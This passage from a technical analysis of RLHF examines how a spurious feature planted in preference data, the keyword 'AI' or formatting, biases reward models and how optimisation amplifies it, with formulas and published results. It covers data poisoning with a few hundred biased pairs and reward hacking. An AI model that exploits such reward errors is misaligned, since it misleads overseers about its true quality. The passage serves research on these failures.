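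Matched pairs are only approximately matched. To test reward models, Hahm and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to write a neutral response and a second version that mentions AI frequently, keeping helpfulness, safety and length the same. A model can fail to follow that instruction. *RATE* describes how rewriting a text to change one property also changes its grammar or tone, and corrects for this with a second rewrite that reverses the change. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the method by adding the feature in one rewrite, removing it in another, and comparing the two results, so both versions carry traces of rewriting.

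Response order also needs a control. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges it tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. If the version with the keyword always came second, a bias toward the first answer would look like a bias against the keyword. Showing the judge every pair in both orders removes this problem. Hahm and colleagues instruct the judge to avoid positional bias in their labelling prompt, which is a weaker safeguard.

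### Asking people

Hahm and colleagues also had people repeat the labelling. They recruited 20 participants through Prolific, a crowdworking site, and gave each one 50 prompts with four responses each. The participants picked the best and worst response to each prompt, using criteria adapted from GPT-4.1's prompt. The researchers dropped seven prompts on which someone had picked the same response as both best and worst, which left 993.

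The keyword appeared only in the best response for 36.05% of prompts and only in the worst for 1.31%, or about 358 prompts against 13 (log-odds of 3.3). People therefore also preferred answers with the keyword by a wide margin, so the imbalance in the main dataset was not specific to GPT-4.1.

The human log-odds are well below GPT-4.1's 5.8, but the gap could come from mistakes rather than a difference in taste. People chose the plain response in 3.5% of mixed pairs and GPT-4.1 in 0.3%. If the participants had agreed with GPT-4.1 on every mixed pair but reversed about 3% of their answers by mistake, the gap would be about the same. Crowdworkers make such mistakes, and some give the task no attention at all. In a small human study for *Judging the Judges*, one volunteer selected "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Dropping contradictory answers wouldn't remove someone who always marked A as best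 and D as worst.

The survey has one label per prompt, so it can't measure how often two people would agree. It also doesn't test whether people like the keyword for its own sake, because the responses came from the policy and differed in quality.

### What agreement between judges can establish

Hahm and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare GPT-4.1's rankings with those of two other models. Each ranking covers four responses, which form six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. It was 0.48 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5, so GPT-4.1 agreed with each model on the order of about three pairs in four.

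Agreement with people was also moderate. GPT-4.1's first choice matched the participant's in 54.16% of cases, and its last choice matched in 42.49%, against 25% by chance for each. It ranked the participant's best response above the worst in 75.35% of cases, against 50% by chance. That is lower than one might hope, because these are the two responses the participant found furthest apart.

At this level of agreement, many individual labels are doubtful, particularly where the responses are of similar quality. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement in preference data rises on complex or ambiguous prompts. More than half of the pairs in the strong dataset contain no keyword, and labelling errors in those pairs would make it harder for a reward model to learn what a good answer is.

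The moderate agreement affects the count of mixed pairs much less. Where GPT-4.1 had ranked a keyword response first and a plain one last, Gemini 3 Pro agreed in 99.8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 99.4%. Even if a tenth of the labels in mixed pairs were reversed at random, the log-odds at the strong level would still be about 2.2, down from 5.8. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that neural networks often tolerate many random labelling errors, but standard training does not remove errors in a consistent direction. The weak level is more vulnerable because a small preference of the judge could outweigh a small difference in quality. Hahm and colleagues give no agreement figures for that level.

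Agreement between AI judges is also weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes on pairs with trusted labels. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, they calculate an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

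GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. Each was right on more than 90% of the pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Models from different companies can therefore share a bias toward a feature and give matching labels because of it. The human survey is better evidence on this point, although people and models may share some biases.

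Bharadwaj and colleagues describe AI judges as a cheap and scalable alternative to human annotation. With RLAIF, a researcher can rerun the matched-pair test for each new feature, writer model or version of the judge without recruiting participants again, as a human survey would require. But the judge's biases then affect every label. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several.

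The risk grows when the model that labels the preference pairs also judges the optimised policy. GPT-4.1 did both in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, so a bias that distorted the labels would also have raised the policy's win rate against the initial policy. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, between GPT-4.1's win-rate judgements and those of other models was 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.77 for a Gemini model (Gemini 3 Pro in the main text, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the appendix). High agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For a planted feature, that set should include matched pairs labelled by people.

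## What the reward model learns from the labels

GPT-4.1 rejected the response with the keyword in about four out of five matched pairs, yet the reward model trained on its choices favoured the keyword. This can happen without any labelling errors. A reward model can only estimate quality imperfectly from the text. In biased data, the keyword is a further clue to which response won, and it is much easier to detect than a wrong fact or bad advice. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, so it gives the keyword some weight.

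The problem also occurs outside language models. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion, when a reward model comes to depend on spurious correlations in its training data. The paper also describes a related failure in CoinRun, a video game where the coin always lies on the right. An agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin, and the two behaviors look the same until the coin is somewhere else.

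### Dividing the credit between quality and the feature

A small linear model shows how much weight the feature should get. It is an illustration, since a real reward model is a neural network and not a weighted sum of two numbers. As in the toy reward, let $s$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise. Quality is

$$q = d\,s + e$$

where $d$ is the average advantage of responses with the feature, and $e$ is the variation in quality among responses of the same kind. The reward model cannot observe $q$. From the text it gets a noisy reading,

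$$m = q + u$$

where the error $u$ stands for everything about quality that the model misses, such as a wrong date in a fluent paragraph. Both $e$ and $u$ average zero, follow normal distributions and are independent of each other and of $s$. The model reads $s$ without error, because finding the word "AI" is easy.

The best estimate of $q$ starts from what $s$ alone reveals, which is an average quality of $d\,s$. The reading differs from that average by $m - d\,s = e + u$, and only part of this difference is real. The best estimate keeps the fraction

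$$k = \frac{\mathrm{var}(e)}{\mathrm{var}(e)+\mathrm{var}(u)}$$

and discards the rest as probable error, which gives

$$\hat{q} = d\,s + k\,(m - d\,s) = k\,m + d\,(1-k)\,s$$

So the weight on measured quality is $k$, and the weight on the feature is $d(1-k)$. With $d = 2$ and $k = 0.7$, the feature adds 0.6 points to a response's score, although the labeller never gave it any credit. A point of measured quality adds only 0.7, so the feature is worth about 0.86 points of measured quality. A response with the feature will therefore outscore one without it whose measured quality is half a point higher.

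Preference data contain comparisons rather than values of $q$, but the division of credit is the same. If the labeller always picks the better response, the best prediction that response 1 beats response 2 is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat{q}_1-\hat{q}_2}{\sqrt{2v}}\right)$$

where $v$ is the uncertainty about $q$ that remains after reading $m$ and $s$. The learned reward is therefore $\hat{q}$ on another scale, with the same ratio between the two weights. Normally distributed noise in the labeller's judgement shrinks both weights by the same factor and also leaves the ratio alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve instead of $\Phi$, but the two curves are so similar that the ratio should hardly change.

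The table gives the feature's weight, $d(1-k)$, for several values.

| Quality gap $d$ | $k = 0.9$ | $k = 0.7$ | $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The weight grows in proportion to the quality gap, and also as the model measures quality less accurately. A model that measured quality perfectly would have $k = 1$ and put no weight on the feature, however strong the correlation.

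The data also affect $k$. If responses of the same kind hardly differ in quality, $\mathrm{var}(e)$ is small, $k$ is close to zero, and nearly all of $d$ goes to the feature. The strong level in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues is probably close to this case, because the presence of "AI" there largely determines which response is preferred.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind makes the estimate of $d(1-k)$ more precise but doesn't reduce $d(1-k)$ itself. This agrees with the proof by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues that reliance on spurious features persists even after training on the whole population of comparisons. Extra data can still help indirectly if it raises $k$ by improving how accurately the reward model measures quality.

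If the labeller dislikes the feature, the bonus $t$ that they add to responses with it, as in the previous section, is negative. The feature's weight becomes $d(1-k) + t$. With $d = 2$, $k = 0.7$ and $t = -0.2$, the weight is still positive, at 0.4. A labeller can therefore reject the feature on matched pairs and still produce a reward model that favours it, if the quality gap is wide enough.

### Why held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

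Using the feature makes a reward model more accurate on data like its training data. In the same example, with $\mathrm{var}(e) = 1$ and the feature in half of the responses, the best estimate that uses the feature has a mean squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for the best linear estimate that ignores it. A model that relies on the feature would therefore score better on test pairs from the same source.

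*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found this pattern in simulated control tasks. Its reward models did well on held-out data, but policies optimised against them performed poorly, and on most tasks a larger dataset did not solve the problem. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. The reward model received that speed as an input and went badly wrong only with the smallest dataset. HalfCheetah corresponds to the linear model with $u$ close to zero, but a language reward model has no input that gives an answer's helpfulness so directly.

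A feature can also make a reward model reverse a correct ranking. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes such reversals to features that are predictive in training but brittle when the text changes. In one example, a reward model correctly scored 2 August 1776 above 4 July as the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The ranking reversed after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer and a sentence calling the other one helpful and safe.

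In the linear model, a reversal like this happens when the added phrases outweigh the difference in measured quality. The test isolates a spurious feature less well than one with a keyword. A warning that an answer may be misleading would be useful if it were true, so there is some reason for the reward to depend on it.

### When the labels determine the sign of the reward gap

The linear model describes a learner that reads quality imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues analyse an ideal one, with unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for any response. For a given prompt, their mixed-pair statistic is

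$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is one of the initial policy's responses with the feature, $y_0$ is one without it, and $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$. The reward gap $\Delta$ is the mean reward of the responses with the feature minus the mean reward of the others. The paper is about sycophancy, but the proofs work for any feature that is either present or absent.

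Theorem 4 states that if a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the labeller's probabilities exactly, $\Delta$ is positive if and only if $B$ is positive. In the proof, the expected loss on a pair is the sum of the labeller's own unpredictability, which no reward can reduce, and the KL divergence between the labeller's probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the fit is exact. The difference in reward then equals the log-odds of the labeller's choice for every pair the policy can produce. Averaging over mixed pairs gives $\Delta = B$, so the two have the same sign.

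Because $B$ averages log-odds, a few very lopsided pairs can determine its sign, as in the example in the previous section. Shapira and colleagues prove that responses with the feature can win any share of mixed pairs below 100% and still have the lower mean reward. In the proof, the probability that these responses lose the rare remaining pairs approaches 1, so their log-odds of winning those pairs fall without limit.

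How much this matters in practice depends on how often the response with the feature wins the other pairs. In the earlier example it won 60% of them, and the sign reverses once its chance of winning in the rare 5% falls below about one in 2,200. If it won 90% of them, that chance would have to fall below one in $10^{18}$, which no real dataset could establish. The reversal is therefore a realistic worry when labellers have a mild preference, but not when the preference is as strong as in the keyword experiment, where the response with "AI" won 99.7% of mixed pairs.

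Theorem 5 drops the assumption that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute difference, over mixed pairs, between the labeller's probabilities and the fitted ones, and suppose that all of these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\Delta \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The correction is needed because log-odds change quickly near 0 and 1, where a small error in a probability can mean a large error in reward. If the probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9 and the average error is 0.02, the correction is 0.22, and any $B$ above that guarantees a positive gap.

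The guarantee is weak for very one-sided data. With a 99.7% win rate, $\delta$ is at most 0.003, so the same average error gives a correction of at least 6.7. This exceeds the log-odds of 5.8 at the strong level, so the theorem would not determine the sign of the gap, although a negative gap would still be surprising.

A bad enough fit can reverse the sign. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses, where $a$ and $b$ have the feature and $c$ and $d$ do not. The labeller prefers $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time, and $c$ to $b$ 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. $B$ is 0.316, mainly because $b$ beats $d$ so often, but the best-fitting rewards have a gap of −0.066.

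A positive gap doesn't show that the reward model rewards the feature itself. In the linear model, the average reward difference between responses with and without the feature is $kd + (1-k)d = d$, whatever the value of $k$. Even a reward model that measured quality perfectly would have this gap, and all of it would come from quality.

The ideal learner in Theorem 4 would also reproduce GPT-4.1's rejection of the keyword on matched pairs if the policy produced such pairs. But Hahm and colleagues' policy would have produced few good answers that lacked the keyword, so a reward model trained on its responses has little evidence about how to score them.

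### Scoring matched pairs

On matched pairs, which measure the feature's own weight, the reward model trained by Hahm and colleagues scored the version with "AI" 0.61 points higher on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a 65% chance that the labeller prefers the keyword version, but GPT-4.1 chose that version in only about one in five similar pairs.

DPO gave nearly the same result. Its implicit reward at the last checkpoint averaged −2.16 with the keyword and −2.68 without it. The keyword version had the higher reward in 74.4% of pairs, compared with 76.9% for the reward model. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't stop the policy from learning the spurious feature.

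The scores for the policy's own responses put the size of this effect in proportion.

| Responses scored | Mean with "AI" | Mean without "AI" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs written by GPT-4.1-mini | 5.84 | 5.23 | 0.61 |
| The policy's own responses | 6.57 | −1.91 | 8.48 |

Plain answers by GPT-4.1-mini scored 5.23 on average, about seven points higher than the policy's plain answers. Both sets of prompts come from HH-RLHF, so the averages should be roughly comparable. The reward model had evidently learned a good deal about quality as well as how to detect a keyword.

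In the linear model, the difference on matched pairs divided by the difference on the policy's own responses equals $1-k$, or about 7% here. This figure is rough because a network's scores may level off for already good answers, in which case the keyword could add more to a mediocre answer than it did in this test.

The pairs have other weaknesses. GPT-4.1-mini had to use the keyword frequently, so the result doesn't show how a single mention affects the reward. The same model wrote the examples that taught the policy to use "AI", and its keyword answers may share phrasing that the reward model learned to recognise. A good control would be a reward model trained on the negligible-level pairs and tested on the same 1,000 prompts. The closest available comparison is with the four outside reward models, which mostly scored the plain version higher.

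### How many biased pairs it takes

Zhang and colleagues measured how the preference for a format grows with the number of inserted pairs. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-it for one pass through the data and tested them on 200 matched pairs per format. The table shows how often the formatted version won.

| Share of inserted pairs | Win rate, bold against plain | Win rate, list against plain |
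|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not given | 79.5% |

A mixture with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs produced win rates of 83.0% and 80.0%, so the reward model could learn both preferences at once.

With 200 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of up to seven points. The rise from 57.5% to 61% for bold could easily be chance, but the rise to 88% is too large to be. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 57.5% as a bias that remained after they deleted every training example with bold text. That is doubtful, because another of their reward models, trained without any pairs containing bold text or lists, preferred bold in only 49% of cases.

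The curves also seem to differ in shape. The preference for lists jumps at the smallest share and then levels off, whereas the preference for bold rises slowly until the share reaches 0.70%. Each mixture has only one result, so the evidence for this difference is weak.

These are very small amounts. Training used batches of 128 pairs, so at a share of 0.70% the average batch contained about 0.9 inserted pairs, and at 0.14% there was one in every five or six batches. The reward model trained on each inserted pair once. It helped that the format appeared in no other training pair, so no other pair reduced the weight the model gave it.

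Hahm and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to evaluate the reward models trained on their mixtures, which contained 0%, 3% or 5% keyword pairs. The feature rate began to rise with N when keyword pairs made up 5% of the data. The effect was then about as large as with the original biased dataset, in which 41% of pairs had the keyword only in the chosen response.

The two experiments used different kinds of pairs, so their results don't show that keywords need seven times as much biased data as bold text. In the keyword pairs, the chosen answer was usually also better, so the reward model could fit the labels largely by quality and use the keyword only for what quality left unexplained. A formatted response and its stripped copy differ only in formatting, so the reward model can't use a difference in quality to explain the label.

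They also measured different outcomes. A matched-pair test can detect a tiny weight on the feature because almost everything else cancels. If the feature adds 0.1 to the reward, and the difference between two matched versions otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the version with the feature wins 84% of the time. Responses drawn independently from a policy vary more. If their rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and are otherwise equal on average, the same 0.1 lets a response with the feature beat one without it only 53% of the time. Best-of-N sampling compares independently drawn responses, so a weight that is obvious on matched pairs may hardly change which response it selects.

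Best-of-N results are also harder to interpret. Most of Hahm and colleagues' best-of-N runs sampled from the policy that puts "AI" into its good answers, so a reward model could raise the feature rate just by recognising quality, as the outside reward models did. The added pairs may therefore have taught the reward model to tell this policy's good answers from its poor ones, as well as to favour the keyword. Scoring matched pairs at each share would separate the two effects.

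The difference between the experiments also looks larger in percentages than in numbers of pairs. If the mixed datasets had 5,120 pairs, like the main one, a 5% share would be 256 pairs and a 3% share about 154. Zhang and colleagues used a much larger dataset, so their shares of 0.35% and 0.70% come to about 250 and 500 pairs. A few hundred pairs may therefore have been enough in both experiments. Neither experiment varied the size of the dataset while holding the number of biased pairs fixed, so it is unclear whether the count or the share matters more.

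## Calculating how far optimisation will move the policy

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores, on average, to responses with a spurious feature. How often the optimised policy uses that feature depends on how often the initial policy used it, how the rewards are spread, and how strong the optimisation is. There are exact formulas for an ideal optimiser and for best-of-N sampling.

### The policy an ideal optimiser would reach

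For a single prompt, the objective from the first section is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the initial policy. If the policy could take any distribution over responses, the best one would be

$$\pi_\kappa(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\kappa r(x,y)}}{Z_\kappa(x)}, \qquad Z_\kappa(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\kappa r(x,y)}\big]$$

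with $\kappa = 1/\beta$. Each response keeps its initial probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and dividing by $Z_\kappa$ makes the results add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues, whose $\beta$ is this $\kappa$, write the weight as $e^{\beta r}$.

To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for $r$ and insert the result into the objective. For any policy $\pi$,

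$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tfrac{1}{\kappa} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\log Z_\kappa - \tfrac{1}{\kappa} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\kappa)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\kappa$ and negative otherwise, so no other policy does as well. The derivation needs $Z_\kappa$ to be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that it always is if there are finitely many possible responses or if the reward has an upper limit. The paper also notes that physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

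Suppose a policy has only two possible responses. The plain one has probability 0.8 and reward 0, and the one with the feature has probability 0.2 and reward 1. At $\kappa = 1$ the weights are 1 and 2.72, so the weighted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.54. After rescaling, the response with the feature has a probability of 0.405.

### From rewards to the feature rate

As before, let $s$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise. Under the ideal policy, the feature rate is the initial policy's average of $s\,e^{\kappa r}$ divided by $Z_\kappa$. Subtracting the initial rate gives Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues:

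$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\kappa}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(s,\,e^{\kappa r}\big)}{Z_\kappa}$$

The feature becomes more common exactly when it covaries with the exponential weight among the initial policy's own responses.

Because the feature is either present or absent, the result also has a simpler form. Let $p$ be the initial feature rate and $p_\kappa$ the rate under the ideal policy. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\kappa r}$ over the initial policy's responses with the feature, and $m_0$ the average over those without it. Then

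$$\frac{p_\kappa}{1-p_\kappa} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If the rewards in both groups follow normal distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$, each average is $\exp(\kappa\mu + \kappa^2\sigma^2/2)$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. The variance term cancels in the ratio, so optimisation multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{\kappa\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The table shows the result for a gap of 1.

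| Initial feature rate | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 3$ | $\kappa = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 16.9% | 60.0% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 83.4% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.3% |

A gap of 0.2 at $\kappa = 5$ has the same effect as a gap of 1 at $\kappa = 1$, so strong optimisation can turn a small preference in the reward model into a large change in behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses the same ideal policy to trace how a systematic shift in the labels changes the model's responses, and notes that nobody has yet measured this effect in real systems.

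The first row stays at zero because reweighting only multiplies existing probabilities. Shapira and colleagues write the change in the feature rate as $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)/Z_\kappa$, which is zero if the initial policy never or always produces the feature. They conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from amplified sycophancy. That is true under weak optimisation, but in the second row the feature rises from 1% to 60% at $\kappa = 5$. The feature reaches half of all responses when $\kappa\Delta = \ln((1-p)/p)$, which is 4.6 for an initial rate of 1% and 13.8 for a rate of one in a million.

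A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a feature's rate is rarely exactly zero. But PPO learns from the responses it samples, and a feature that appears once in a million responses will probably never come up during training. The formula is therefore likely to overstate the risk for such rare features.

It also applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose the 20% is an average, with a rate of 40% on half of the prompts and zero on the rest. At $\kappa = 3$ and a gap of 1, the rate rises to 93% on the first half and stays at zero on the other, for an average of 46.5% instead of 83.4%.

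### Weak optimisation and the reward gap

When $\kappa$ is small, $e^{\kappa r}$ is close to $1 + \kappa r$, and the change in the feature rate becomes

$$p_\kappa - p \approx \kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s, r) = \kappa\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

For a starting rate of 20% and a gap of 1, this approximation gives 36% at $\kappa = 1$; the exact value is 40.5%. More generally, by Theorem 2, if the covariance between feature and reward, averaged over prompts, is positive, then the feature rate rises for every $\kappa$ up to some positive limit.

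On a single prompt, the covariance has the same sign as the reward gap. Over many prompts, the average covariance and the average gap may have different signs, because each prompt's gap is weighted by $p(1-p)$. For example, if one prompt has a gap of 2 and a feature rate of 2%, and another has a gap of −0.5 and a feature rate of 50%, the average gap is 0.75. But the covariances are about 0.04 and −0.125, so their average is negative and weak optimisation makes the feature rarer overall.

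The theorem doesn't give the limit on $\kappa$, which can be very low. Consider a version of the earlier example in which rare, heavy losses outweigh many mild wins. Plain responses all have a reward of 0, while 95% of responses with the feature have a reward of 0.405 and the other 5% have a reward of −9.21. The gap is −0.08, so the feature should become rarer, but this happens only while $\kappa$ is below about 0.04. At $\kappa = 1$, the odds of the feature are 1.4 times their initial value. A terrible response can lose no more than its initial probability, so past a certain point, lowering its reward further has almost no effect. The mean gap can therefore give the wrong sign for the change in the feature's odds at almost any strength a developer would use, so $m_1/m_0$ is safer to calculate.

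### Best-of-N sampling

For best-of-N, let $U(y)$ be the share of the initial policy's responses whose reward is no higher than that of $y$. A given response wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ draws could be the winner, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of each response by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$. Theorem 3 follows, provided there are no ties:

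$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(s,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

With $N = 2$, the weight is 2 for the highest-scoring response, 1 for a median one and close to 0 for the worst. The formula describes the sampling procedure itself and doesn't assume an ideal optimiser. Only the order of the rewards matters, so doubling them all changes nothing. A response with the feature can be selected only if it is drawn, which caps the feature rate at $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 1\%$, best-of-16 can't raise the rate above 14.9%.

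*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives two other constants. The selected response beats a fresh one from the initial policy with probability $N/(N+1)$, and the KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. For $N = 16$, these are 94% and 1.8. The 94% is based on the reward model's own scores, and labellers could prefer the selected response at a different rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning raised the reward more slowly per unit of KL than best-of-N did, so matching the KL divergence doesn't give a simple conversion between the two.

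### Checking the calculation on published results

Hahm and colleagues report data that can be used to test this reasoning. They took the variant of their policy that puts "AI" into about half of its responses whatever the prompt, trained a reward model on its labelled responses, and used that model to select responses with best-of-N. The keyword appeared in 45.4% of responses at $N = 1$, 65.0% at $N = 2$, 81.6% at $N = 4$, 93.6% at $N = 8$ and 97.2% at $N = 16$.

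Let $w$ be the probability that the response with the keyword has the higher reward when one of two draws contains it and the other doesn't. If all prompts are alike, the feature rate at $N = 2$ is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,w$$

Setting $p = 0.454$ and $w = 1$ gives 70.2%. The observed 65.0% requires $w = (0.650 - 0.206)/0.496$, or about 0.90. The reward model therefore seems to have scored the response with the keyword higher in roughly nine out of ten mixed draws.

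This estimate is sensitive to the starting rate. The same policy's rate was about 49.6% in a separate sample, and using that figure instead of 45.4% lowers $w$ to 0.81.

The larger values of $N$ provide a further test. If the rewards in each group follow normal distributions with equal variance, a 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations between their means, which determines the prediction for every other $N$. The last column of the table assumes instead that the response with the keyword always wins but that the feature rate varies between prompts, following a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 0.23.

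| $N$ | Observed | Always wins, prompts alike | Wins 90%, prompts alike | Always wins, prompts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 97.2% | Over 99.9% | 96.4% | 97.0% |

The last two columns both use the observed rates at $N = 1$ and $N = 2$, and both match the rest of the series to within two percentage points. If this test used 500 prompts, as the main experiment did, sampling error alone could explain the differences. The series can't show whether the reward model sometimes preferred the plain response or whether some prompts rarely produced the keyword. Drawing many responses to each prompt and recording each prompt's feature rate would distinguish the two explanations.

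### Extreme rewards

Because the weight $e^{\kappa r}$ grows quickly with reward, a few responses with very high rewards can dominate the result under strong optimisation. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose every response with the feature has a reward of 1, while 1% of the plain responses have a reward of 5 and the rest have a reward of 0. The mean reward is then 0.95 higher for responses with the feature. Starting from 20%, the feature rate rises to 27% at $\kappa = 0.5$, returns to 20% near $\kappa = 1.05$, and falls to 0.8% at $\kappa = 2$, where the few high-reward plain responses dominate. Best-of-N reverses much later in this example. The feature rate is 86% at $N = 16$ and drops below 20% only when $N$ exceeds 200.

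The reversal can also happen with normally distributed rewards if the two groups have different variances. The odds are then multiplied by $\exp\big(\kappa\Delta + \kappa^2(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2)/2\big)$, and the squared term eventually outweighs the linear one. With $\Delta = 1$ and standard deviations of 1 with the feature and 1.5 without it, the feature rate peaks at $\kappa = 0.8$ and returns to its starting value at $\kappa = 1.6$. Conversely, a feature with a lower average reward can still spread if a few of the responses containing it score extremely high, which is more worrying for anyone checking a reward model.

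If rewards have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, the KL penalty may also stop protecting quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) splits the reward into true quality and an error, and proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no gain in quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that the penalty is an average, so it need not grow in proportion when a policy moves a little probability to extreme rewards. The reassuring result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for light-tailed errors requires the error to be independent of quality. That guarantee doesn't carry over to deliberately biased data, where the reward for the feature is an error correlated with quality by design.

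### Real optimisers

The formula's predictions are unrealistic at the settings people use. With the $\kappa$ of 1,000 that Hahm and colleagues used for PPO, a response that scores just 0.01 higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight. The ideal policy would therefore give nearly all its probability to the highest-scoring response to each prompt, but training stops long before the policy reaches that point.

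A network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small $\beta$ then pushes training towards a very narrow set of outputs, and describes this as a qualitative prediction. The feature rate would depend on which outputs remained. Two runs with the same $\beta$ can also behave differently depending on how the developer implements the KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that one common estimate of the KL divergence made training collapse when added to the reward, but kept it stable when placed in the loss.

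Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how closely real training follows the calculation, in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They retrained a reward model to produce eight versions that valued headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than the original did. They then trained six existing policies for 200 more steps with each version. Before these runs, they calculated the covariance, across responses to the same prompt, between each feature and the change in reward. This is the weak-optimisation formula applied to an edit of the reward model.

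The forecast got the direction right for all 20 changes where its sign was the same for every starting policy, and it explained 82% of the standardised change in formatting and length. These figures exclude two of the eight reward models, under a rule fixed in advance, because response length ran out of control. All the policies were versions of one small 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the forecast may work less well elsewhere.

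The theory predicted the size of the change less accurately. With $\beta = 0.005$, the formula's coefficient is $1/\beta = 200$, but the coefficients that fitted the results were between 41 and 49. In another set of runs, the initial speed of the change didn't depend on $\beta$. The change later levelled off, at a level that would grow by a factor of about 1.4 for each halving of $\beta$, whereas the theory predicts a factor of 2. A developer can therefore use the covariance to predict which way a feature will move and which features will move most, but needs a trial run to find the coefficient.

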